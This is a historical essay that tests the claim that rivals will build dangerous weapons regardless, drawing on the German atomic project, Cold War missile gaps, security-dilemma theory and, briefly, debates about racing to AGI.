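# Did Rivals Really Build It Anyway? The Claim Tested Against Past Weapons Races

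## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People who build a dangerous weapon often defend the work by claiming that a rival will build it whatever they do. British and American scientists made this claim about the atomic bomb during the Second World War. American officials made it about bombers, missiles and the hydrogen bomb in the early Cold War, Soviet officials made it about germ weapons, and people now make it about research on dangerous viruses and about advanced artificial intelligence. Part of the claim is factual, about what the rival is doing, and historians can often check that part once archives open and the participants write their memoirs.

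Richard Feynman, later a Nobel laureate in physics, gave a short version of the claim in *Los Alamos From Below*. He was a graduate student at Princeton when a colleague told him about a secret project to separate the isotopes of uranium for a bomb. Feynman refused to join and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to pace the floor. He thought that the Germans had Hitler and a bomb was obviously possible, and the idea that they might get one first was "very much of a fright". He had a desk on the project by four o'clock that afternoon.

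### The argument in steps

Feynman's three minutes compress a longer chain of reasoning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, took apart the version that people now apply to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. They found four assumptions in it: the technology is feasible soon, sole control of it brings a decisive advantage, it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. Put in terms of weapons, with the conclusion added, the racing argument goes like this ("we" stands for whoever is making it):

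1. It is possible to build the weapon within a few years.
2. A state that has the weapon while its enemy lacks it can force its will on that enemy.
3. If the rival were that state, the result would be a disaster.
4. The rival will build the weapon whether or not we do. *(This is the inevitability premise, the step under test.)*
5. So if we hold back, the weapon still comes into the world, and the rival has it first.
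6. So we should build the weapon, and build it first.

Step 4 is stronger than the assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, which requires only that somebody else is racing or probably will. The words "whether or not we do" add that our conduct makes no difference. Step 5 depends on this addition, because if the rival would stop when we stopped, holding back might keep the weapon from being built.

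Game theory makes the difference exact. The political scientist Robert Jervis used two simple games to describe states that must each decide whether to arm. In Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the games differ only in how a state ranks the four possible outcomes, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome, from one state's side | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
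| It arms, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other arms | 4 | 4 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by arming no matter what the other side does. A rival with those preferences fits the inevitability premise. A rival in a Stag Hunt arms only if it expects us to arm, so our choice matters a good deal. Jervis adds that when the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats indefinitely, it comes to resemble the Stag Hunt, because each side would then give up the option of arming if the other did the same.

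The ranking also matters for the people who make the argument, because "they will build it anyway" is a reason to build only for someone who would prefer that nobody had the weapon. A government with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences wants the weapon even if its rival abstains, so the rival's plans are not really its reason for building.

People sometimes assume the premise without stating it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The writer considered three cases: Britain builds alone and gains an advantage, Russia builds alone and Britain is much worse off, or both build and end up where they started, but with less money. He concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the case in which neither country builds, so he never had to consider whether Russia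 would hold back if Britain did.

### Three questions

The inevitability premise bundles together three claims, and a piece of evidence may support one of them while leaving the others untouched. It helps to ask about them separately:

- *Existence:* was the rival working on the weapon?
- *Timing:* would the rival's weapon have arrived in time to matter?
- *Independence:* would the rival have gone ahead had we held back?

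Suppose two invented countries, Norland and Surland, are at war, and scientists in Norland fear that Surland is developing a new poison gas. Surland does have a gas laboratory, with twelve chemists, so the claim passes the test of existence. It fails on timing, because the chemists are eight years from a usable weapon and the war will end in two. It also fails on independence, because Surland's war minister set up the laboratory only after a spy reported on Norland's, and would willingly close it if Norland closed its own. An official in Norland who hears about the twelve chemists will feel vindicated, although he is wrong about both timing and independence.

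In a second version of the story, Surland has no laboratory, but its ruler has firmly decided to start a programme next spring whatever Norland does, and he owns a factory that could produce the gas within months. A spy who reports that Surland has no programme is correct, but Norland would still be foolish to relax.

The existence of a rival programme needs careful definition, because "working on it" can mean anything from a few professors with a small grant to an industry. A *sprint* is a crash programme with large resources, rather than research at a normal pace. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the atomic bomb, took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. A rival can do research without sprinting, and people who fear a sprint may easily take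 the research as proof of one.

What counts as "in time to matter" depends on how much harm a state would suffer from being behind for a while. Jervis points out that a state which can survive a period of inferiority can wait to see what the other side does before responding. The Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country was in that position. The programme's advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed on when the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb and still disagreed about whether that was too soon.

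Independence is the hardest of the three to settle, since it concerns something that did not happen. Historians can learn from archives whether a programme existed and how far it had got, but not what Stalin would have ordered if there had been no American bomb. They have to judge independence from indirect signs, such as whether the rival started before it knew of our work, what reasons its leaders gave one another in private, and whether it carried on after we stopped. "Held back" is also vague. It might mean never starting, going slowly or offering a deal, and a rival that would ignore a quiet decision not to start might still accept a deal.

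What Jervis calls the *security dilemma* is a general reason to doubt independence. Steps that one state takes for its own safety often make another state less safe, and the other arms in response. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. The Germans saw this clearly, but the British often overlooked it. In such cases, a rival's programme may be partly a response to ours, and the rival's officials may be telling their own government that *we* would build the weapon anyway.

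Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point against racing to AGI. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A state that races because it expects its opponent to race can persuade the opponent that racing is necessary, and so make its own prediction come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the same worry about China. A state that refrains also keeps other tools, such as deterrence and negotiation. This argument seems right for two powers at peace, but it is much weaker for Britain and Germany in 1940, which were already at war and in no position to bargain over uranium.

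### Why the date matters

Each of the three answers can change from year to year. The atomic bomb is the clearest example, because the situation changed several times during the same project.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in Birmingham, explained to the British government how a uranium bomb might work. Like the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard alerted President Roosevelt, their memorandum was written out of concern about Germany. They did not claim to know what the Germans were doing. They reasoned, in a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, that because the theory was all in print, it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. But they also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet connected isotope separation with a bomb (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls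 Memorandum, March 1940*). They advised the government to assume that Germany had the weapon or would have it. They argued that production should start as soon as possible, because no shelter would be effective against such a bomb and the best reply was the threat of a similar one.

They also asked for strict secrecy, in case a rumour gave a German scientist the right idea. This request is slightly at odds with the rest of their argument, because if a rumour from Birmingham could start a German programme, then whether Germany started one depended partly on what the British did.

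Germany decided in June 1942 against a sprint to build a bomb. Its armaments minister and its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Allies, whose own project was just then growing, did not know this. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Allied project to deter Hitler from using a bomb, began to doubt the German threat, reasoning that if the work was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that towards the end of 1944 it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

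Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. When he asked why, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the project to begin with. None of these reasons involves a German bomb, and the project continued after the belief that had brought many of the scientists into it was gone.

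The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, ten years after Einstein's letter, so by then a hostile power was building the bomb. Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist and later the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, used this to defend the American work in an interview with the Academy of Achievement. He said that the Nazi bomb he and others had feared never came, but that the Soviets needed only four more years to catch up, so the work had to be done. This fails as a defence of the original belief because it substitutes the Soviet Union for Germany. It also leaves open whether the Soviets would have built a bomb regardless of the American one, since Teller himself says that they caught up after American success had made it clear that a bomb was possible.

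### True beliefs and reasonable ones

It would be unfair to judge Frisch and Peierls by what Germany decided two years later. A belief about what a rival is doing can be false but still reasonable, given the evidence that people had, or could have got, at the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that the fear of a Nazi bomb was mistaken, but that the American scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

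A little arithmetic makes this less paradoxical. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will have the weapon in time if we hold back, *L* the loss we would suffer by facing it without one of our own, and *C* the cost of building, including any new dangers that the weapon brings. If building would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

At a probability of one in ten, building makes sense if the loss is more than ten times the cost. Refugees from Hitler put the loss very high, so they could think a German bomb unlikely and still think it right to build. The weak point is *p*, the probability that a rival builds *if we hold back*. A rival who would arm only in response to us does not raise *p*. The estimate also needs revising as news comes in, which is roughly what Rotblat did in 1944.

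Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, warned that critics who know how a story ended overrate how well they would have judged it. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, Davis (2008) proposed a rough scale of blame. Analysts are to blame if ordinary methods would have given a sound judgement and they did not use them. Managers are to blame if suitable methods existed but other priorities crowded them out, and leaders are to blame if politics interfered. If no available method would have worked, the scale says to "blame history". Applied to weapons races, it suggests asking what the builders did to find out about the rival, as well as what they believed.

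One error Davis describes is *mirror imaging*, which means assuming that a rival knows, wants and does what we would in its place. He notes that specialists resent the accusation, often with good reason, because they have spent years studying foreign leaders. But their knowledge always has holes, and they tend to fill them with whatever would seem sensible to a rational American. Someone who has just discovered that a weapon is feasible, and finds it alarming, will readily suppose that the enemy has made the same discovery and drawn the same conclusion. Mirror imaging can produce a *gap*, which here means a belief that a rival leads in some weapon, whether or not it does. An example is the "missile gap" that worried Washington in the late 1950s.

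A state can replace such guesses with knowledge in two ways. *Intelligence* is what it learns about another state without that state's consent, through spies, intercepted messages or photographs from above. US intelligence agencies record their agreed judgement on a question in a National Intelligence Estimate. *Verification* is any agreed way for one party to check what another is doing, such as inspections or declarations. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a United Nations expert panel, describes it as gathering and analysing information to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". The panel conceded that some violations may escape detection, particularly where the equipment also has innocent uses.

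Verification differs from intelligence in that the observed country has consented to it, though both can use the same equipment. A satellite photograph of a Soviet missile site in 1961 was intelligence. In Article V of the *SALT I* (1972) Interim Agreement, which limited long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that in practice this meant satellites. From then on, a photograph of the same site could serve as verification.

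### The choice of cases

A case can test the inevitability premise only if the builders cited a rival and later records show what that rival was actually doing. The German atomic project meets both conditions, as do the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s and the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb. So does Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that hid much of the Soviet germ-weapons programme from the early 1970s on; there the builders were Soviet and the feared rival was the United States. Gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, meets the conditions less clearly, because the rival is often identified only as "others" and some of the work is recent. Programmes whose records are still closed have to be excluded, which introduces bias.

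## Three views of the historical record

Many of the people who argue about past weapons races worked on the weapons, and they drew different lessons. Some concluded that the rival was often imaginary, while others concluded that determined rivals build whatever anyone else does. A third group thinks the rivals were real but built their weapons partly because others feared them.

### The rival was often imaginary

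In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg went to work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He studied how to deter a Soviet surprise attack and had clearance to read the secret estimates of Soviet missile strength. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls the belief that Americans were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". He came to think that this fear and the earlier fear of a race with Hitler were both unfounded. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the term "mistaken sprints" for projects that grow out of such fears.

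Belfield and Ruhl object to more than bad intelligence. A sprint is so expensive, and troubles so many of the scientists it needs, that a government can hardly launch one unless people believe an enemy is about to get the weapon. Without that belief, the project would probably have been smaller or later. If the supposed rival was not sprinting either, nobody else was going to produce the weapon on that schedule, so the sprint itself determined when it arrived. On this view, the racing argument is wrong to assume that the weapon will be built even if we hold back. Belfield and Ruhl add that a sprint helps whoever builds the weapon next to do so sooner. Without the American project, they argue, the Soviets would have had no secrets to steal and could not have built their own bomb so quickly.

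Ellsberg also drew a conclusion about Soviet motives. For a few years around 1960, a large Soviet missile force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. If the Soviet leaders had been planning world conquest, that was the time to build one quickly, and they did not. For Ellsberg, this "virtually demolished" the premise that they resembled Hitler, a premise that the mistake about their arsenal had supported. The inference is not conclusive, because a government may also skip a crash programme when its first model is poor. According to *Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry by George Downs, Daniel Moran and others, the early Soviet missiles were cumbersome in design.

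Secrecy made the error hard to correct. Outsiders could not check the estimates, and the insiders who read them tended to trust them because they were secret. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote. Belfield and Ruhl say that officials sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy and then kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Meanwhile, in Ellsberg's account, he and his colleagues were working conscientiously "on a wrong problem" and neglecting the dangers of both superpowers' real arsenals.

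Belfield and Ruhl do not say that every sprint is a mistake, or that every mistaken sprint does harm. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term *suboptimal arming* for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". A state can overrate its rival and still end up with roughly the forces it needs. They propose a fairly modest remedy, which is for leaders to collect a great deal of intelligence on what other states can and intend to do, and to assess it soberly.

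### Determined rivals build

False alarms are well documented, partly because the people who raised them have written about their regret. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked with Ellsberg at RAND, complained that the missile gap had produced a "confessional literature" and an academic industry explaining one overestimate, while few people had asked how often Americans underestimated Soviet forces. He compared official forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers with what the Soviets later deployed. In 49 of 51 cases, the actual number was above the middle of the forecast range.

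He attributed much of this to mirror imaging. In the mid-1960s many American strategists thought about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, since that many could destroy an enemy's main cities. They assumed Soviet leaders thought the same and would stop there. Mirror imaging can therefore lead analysts to underestimate a rival as well as overestimate it.

More broadly, Wohlstetter disputed the theory that arsenals grow in a spiral because each side exaggerates the threat from the other. He agreed that states arm with their opponents in mind. But governments also want many other things, and they will pay only so much for each. As an example of theorists forgetting this, he cited a 1958 study by the National Planning Association. In its scenario, the Soviets would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then build half a million missiles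 to destroy those. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and both governments would have given up long before that point.

A frightening estimate can lead a state to do less. The main example in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter, 1974) is Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, who decided against a full missile defence of American cities because the Soviet missile force was large and could grow further. A low estimate can also lead a state to spend more. In the 1950s the United States paid for huge air defences partly because the influential early studies assumed that it would not face intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s.

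This reasoning creates a problem for people who favour restraint. A government that wants to be ahead, but not enough to do whatever that takes, may build *because* it expects the other side not to match it. Wohlstetter thought this might partly explain why the Soviets overtook the Americans in number of missiles. The inevitability premise is false of such a rival, since it watches what we do and takes advantage of it, but holding back would only encourage it to build.

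The best-known sentence on this side of the argument comes from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) quotes his testimony to the Senate Budget Committee on 21 February 1979 as "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, told senators in January 1981 that Brown had said "When we stop they build", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that hearing. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) has "when we slow down". The wording matters because a rival that ignores a slowdown might still respond to a cut.

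Brown's sentence describes what happened, but it doesn't quite prove that the Soviets acted independently, as people often assume, because weapons take years to build and a response may come long after its cause. Wohlstetter himself approvingly quotes a description of the superpowers' interaction as "muffled, lagged and very complex". In the Congressional Record (1979), Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quotes Brown's testimony that the Soviet build-up had been under way "for over 15 years", so it must have begun by early 1964. Wohlstetter puts the peak of American strategic spending at 1956 to 1961. The Soviets of the 1970s could therefore have been carrying out plans made in response to an American build-up that had already finished. They could also have wanted superiority all along, and Brown's sentence is consistent with both explanations. Krepon points out that Brown supported arms control,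 so he presumably thought an agreement could limit Soviet forces even where American cuts did not.

Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, attacks what he calls the "inaction-inaction" model, the idea that American restraint produces Soviet or Russian restraint. He quotes an American expert who predicted in 1972 that, with missile defences limited by treaty, the Russians would have "little excuse" to build more missile sites. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew steeply after the treaty, but this is weaker evidence against the prediction than it might seem, because the United States was fitting multiple warheads to its own missiles in the same years. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne make the same case against people who blame the arms race on America and expect its opponents to stop when it does.

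### The belief helps to make itself true

John Herz introduced the phrase "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), before Jervis's article. He traced the dilemma to groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Since none of them can ever feel entirely secure, each keeps gathering power against the others, even if no group wants conquest, and the process has no natural end.

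Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had already put a similar idea into equations. If *x* is the amount of arms one state has and *y* the amount its rival has, the usual form is:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the expense of arming restrains each state. The last terms, *g* and *h*, stand for ambitions or grievances that would make each state arm even if the other had no weapons. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, the reactions outweigh the restraint and both arsenals keep growing, but if *kl* is smaller, they settle at some level.

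Downs objects in *Arms Race* that states in this model react to each other like automatons, and nobody should try to measure *l* for the Soviet Union. The equations still help show what people disagree about. Someone who asserts the inevitability premise is claiming that *l* is close to zero and *h* is large. Herz's account implies that *l* is large. The opportunist that Wohlstetter described has a negative *l*, because it builds more when its rival has less. Ellsberg argues that Americans were reacting to a *y* that existed mostly on paper.

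In Richardson's model a state reacts to its rival's weapons, but Jervis showed that expecting a rival to act can be enough to cause a reaction. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who says he doubts the others will stay gives them reason to think he is about to leave to chase a rabbit. That makes them more likely to leave too, so his doubt becomes reasonable.

Even slight doubt about a rival's restraint may be enough to make a state arm. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, arming alone at 8, an arms race at 4, and being caught without the weapon at −14. (The numbers are invented, but they follow the Stag Hunt order.) If *q* is the probability that the rival arms, then holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 14*q*, and arming is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.1. If *q* is any higher, even a state that sincerely prefers a world without the weapon will build it. A rival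 with the same preferences that sees this has good reason to build it too. Each government can then cite the other's programme as evidence that its own decision was right.

If being caught without the weapon is worth 2 instead of −14, the threshold rises to one in two. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited is what "most strongly drives the security dilemma". He illustrated this with a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that many of them would stay if most of the others stayed, and were tempted to leave early only because the last to leave would get the worst price. The guarantee would let them wait. The equivalent for a weapon would be anything that makes coming second less bad.

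Jervis also saw a limit to this, because even governments content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. Some fear of the other side is therefore reasonable, however friendly that side is today.

The American version of the argument concerned planning. Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, criticized the arms race in *Race to Oblivion* (1970). Wohlstetter cites the book as a source for the view he was attacking, that excessive concern for safety drives the arms race. As he summarizes it, American planners cannot know what the Soviets will have in several years, so they assume the worst and build for it, which forces Soviet planners to do the same. He also quotes, without naming its author, the claim that the United States "invariably set the rate and scale" for most steps in the race.

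McNamara came to agree with much of this. In a 1967 speech that Krepon reprints for Arms Control Wonk, he said that one side's build-up, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He had reasoned this way himself in December 1962, when he told President Kennedy that his advice on strategic forces was to take the estimated requirement "and double it". A Soviet planner could hardly have known that half of the resulting force was a safety margin.

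How often this mechanism drove a race is a separate question. Downs describes how theorists in the 1970s and 1980s added psychology to the spiral: leaders underrate how far a rival's arms come from fear or domestic politics, and they assume the rival can see that their own are defensive. More recent researchers have found less of this misjudgment. In several naval races, including the one between Britain and Germany before 1914, once the textbook example of a spiral, they found a weaker state deliberately trying to gain on a stronger one. The logic of the security dilemma seems sound to me, but we can't tell from it alone whether a particular rival was frightened or ambitious.

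### Pressure at home

A related claim is that the rival hardly matters, because new weapons come mainly from laboratories, companies and armed services that want to build them and cite the enemy as justification. In the same 1967 speech, McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which people in many places press the government to buy any system that works well. Les Aspin, then a congressman, went further in 1974, saying that "the competition, always, in our Defense Department is never the Soviet Union" but the Army against the Navy.

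Wohlstetter, who quotes Aspin, accepted that bureaucratic rivalry matters a great deal but denied that it must push spending up, because other officials compete for the same money and some have the job of cutting budgets. Large organisations are also better known for resisting new things than for inventing them. He noticed that some critics believed in both the spiral and the race at home, although the two explanations conflict, since a Pentagon that is competing with itself is not reacting to the Soviets.

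If pressure at home drives weapons programmes in every country, the rival's laboratories and generals would get their weapon whatever we did. The inevitability premise would then be true, though not because the rival is especially aggressive. So it matters a lot whether domestic pressure drives the rival's programme too.

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Evangelista compared how major nuclear weapons decisions began in the United States and the Soviet Union. He used designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence, documents from the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences. He found that new American weapons came "from the bottom", when corporate or government researchers and military officers promoted an idea, while in the centralised Soviet system they came "from the top", in response to developments abroad.

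If Evangelista is right, the premise that a rival would build a weapon anyway was truer of the United States than of the Soviet Union. American researchers were promoting new weapons without waiting for a Soviet example. The premise was less accurate about the Soviets, at least where their leaders were waiting for a foreign lead. But the Soviets could respond to an American weapon without copying it. They put few resources into bombers and tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States had managed a successful test of its own. We also cannot tell from how a programme began whether it would later have stopped, since by then it had its own factories and generals.

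### The facts in dispute

Much of this quarrel is about values and temperament, but some of it concerns facts that historians can look into:

1. *Did the rival have a programme, and was it big enough and early enough to matter?* Ellsberg's and Belfield's case depends on this more than the others do. Jervis's argument could survive the discovery of a large rival programme, so long as it grew out of fear. The evidence to look for is money, staff, factories and finished weapons, rather than a rival's boasts.

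2. *Would the rival have gone ahead had we held back?* This divides Brown from York. Two states building at the same time proves little. Moran argues in *Arms Race* that many navies expanded in the 1890s less to outbuild one another than because admirals everywhere had at last worked out what a modern warship should look like.

3. *Was the belief in the rival a cause of the programme or an excuse for it?* If officials wanted the weapon before the alarm, or kept building after the alarm proved false, the belief was probably doing less work than they said. It may have been both at once, a sincere reason for the scientists who joined and a convenient one for the officials who hired them.

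4. *What could the builders have known at the time?* Even the basic record of American forecasting is in dispute. Against Wohlstetter's count, an article in The New York Review of Books maintains that the Soviet threat very seldom turned out greater than the intelligence agencies' "worst case", and that government experts usually overestimated it. Wohlstetter had used the defence secretary's annual forecasts instead of the agencies' own, but he gave a reason: the secretary had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest intelligence estimate. For missile and bomber numbers in the 1960s, then, the two claims are hard to reconcile.

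## The German atomic bomb that the Manhattan Project was built to beat

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, a process called nuclear fission. They published the discovery in a journal in January 1939, so neither side started with a secret. According to Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, physicists at a nearby Berlin institute learned of fission from the journal, like everyone else, and physicists all over the world soon realised that it might make a bomb possible.

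German scientists approached their government within months. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a Hamburg chemist who advised the army on explosives, wrote to it about fission. He explained many years later that pure science got no support in Germany at the time: "The War Office had the money and so we went to them." The German project therefore began partly as a search for grants, with no foreign bomb to respond to. Germany also banned the export of uranium compounds that spring (Preston, 2016, *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*). The letter from Einstein and Szilard to President Roosevelt followed on 2 August and described extremely powerful uranium bombs as "conceivable" but far from certain.

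When war broke out in September, the German Army Ordnance Office took over the work. It requisitioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and drafted scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics. In December Heisenberg reported that ordinary uranium could fuel a reactor, but that an explosive would require enriched uranium.

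Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which a bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically identical and barely heavier, so separating the two is very difficult. A bomb can also use plutonium, a different element that forms from some of the uranium-238 in a reactor and can be extracted chemically. Two American physicists published the main clue to the plutonium route in June 1940, in the last article on fission to appear in the United States during the war, and the Germans read it.

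Frisch and Peierls had by then written their memorandum in Birmingham. Besides explaining the physics, they suggested that intelligence agents watch the Czech uranium mines under German control, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes. But they warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention and could finish its work in several months, so it would be too late to start work on a bomb once Germany was known to have one.

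They badly underestimated how large the plant would have to be and how long it would take to build. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Americans later enriched their uranium, two of the plants each needed nearly 20,000 construction workers, and by the end of the war the site was using close to one percent of the country's electricity. The mistake made the German threat look worse than it was, because a small plant that can be built quickly is easier to hide than an enormous one. As the Americans learned how much a bomb required, they also had reason to think they would have noticed a German effort on that scale.

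### June 1942

By the end of 1941 the German army was in trouble in Russia, and the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office decided to give up the uranium project. On 26 February 1942 the scientists lectured on nuclear power to invited officials, and on 4 June they met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister. Speer concluded that pursuing a bomb for this war was futile and put his resources into the V-2 rocket. The project kept some funding under the civilian Reich Research Council, with a reactor as its goal. On 1 July the army handed back the institute in Berlin.

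After the war, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Heisenberg told his colleagues there that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men (quoted in Mark Walker, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, 2024).

Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the reactor laboratory in Chicago, knew nothing of the Speer meeting. On 22 June, eighteen days after it, he warned that the German threat was even closer than his colleagues thought. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German project and that his memo asked for more of it. Wellerstein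 thinks the fear was genuine. It was also convenient, because Compton wanted the American project to move faster.

The memo is a clear example of mirror imaging, because Compton assumed that a rival with American knowledge would make the same choice as the Americans. Reed's (2025) review of Walker's book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes the months from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both programmes, "but in opposite ways". The Germans knew a bomb was possible but concluded that it would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans expanded their work because a bomb might be decisive if the war went on long enough.

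### The projects in numbers

After mid-1942 the two projects were hardly comparable. Most of the figures below come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which uses Manhattan Project records to estimate what Germany would have needed. The number of German scientists is from Kant.

| | Germany | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about 10 million marks | about 2 billion dollars |
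| People | 70 to 100 scientists | about 125,000 workers at the peak in mid-1944 |
| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | none, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn | nine in the United States |
| Uranium metal | about 13,700 kg made during the whole war | 100,000 kg in a single reactor at Oak Ridge |
| First self-sustaining reactor | never achieved | December 1942 |

The table compares German scientists with American workers of all kinds, so it exaggerates the difference in staff. The difference in spending is easier to interpret. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the American project cost 500 times as much. Popp and colleagues estimate that spending two billion marks burdened the German economy about as much as spending two billion dollars burdened the American one. By that estimate, the American burden was still 200 times greater. The electricity for one enrichment plant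 at Oak Ridge cost nearly 8 million dollars, about twice what Germany spent on its entire project.

Before there were working reactors, only cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, could make even a trace of plutonium for chemists to study. Germany was building one in Heidelberg, but it did not run until shortly before the end of the war.

The reactor experiments show how recent the American lead was. Around May 1942, Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel, in Leipzig, built an assembly of uranium and heavy water that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. Heavy water slows neutrons, which makes fission in natural uranium more likely. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got the same result with graphite a month or so later. Neither assembly could sustain a chain reaction. By December Fermi had more than 350 tonnes of graphite and a working reactor. The last German experiment, in early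 1945, had about 1.4 tonnes of heavy water and still could not sustain a chain reaction.

### Could Germany have done it?

Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb. Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars, and an imitation would have been an easy target for Allied bombers. They treat plutonium more cautiously and work through the most favourable case they can construct:

1. To change the course of the war, Germany needed several bombs by the Allied landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest.
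2. Hanford, the American plutonium site, cost about 390 million dollars, roughly half as much as the V-2. That programme used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, which the study takes as an upper limit for the workforce of a German bomb project. Money and labour might therefore have been just sufficient.
3. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt reactor would have taken 80 days to make the 6 kilograms needed for one bomb, and chemists would then have had to separate them from intensely radioactive fuel.
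4. The Manhattan Project took three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce four bombs, and about three years of research had come before that. The Germans learned of the plutonium route in June 1940, which left four years for everything.

They conclude that Germany could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940, and that even then the chance of success was very low. In mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need a new weapon. The timetable also assumes no major delays, but a shortage of heavy water alone could have caused one. Germany relied on a Norwegian plant that at first made 10 kilograms a month, while an American reactor with 6,300 kilograms ran at only 0.3 megawatts.

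The German scientists also lacked a theory of the bomb. An army report of February 1942, based on 140 secret papers, described plutonium as promising in its introduction, but its technical chapters covered neither plutonium nor the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process that makes a bomb explode. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed.

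### Did the German scientists try?

Walker agrees that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb. In his view, whether its scientists tried to build one depends on what "try" means, because they got as far as they could with the materials they had but did not attempt the huge effort a bomb obviously required.

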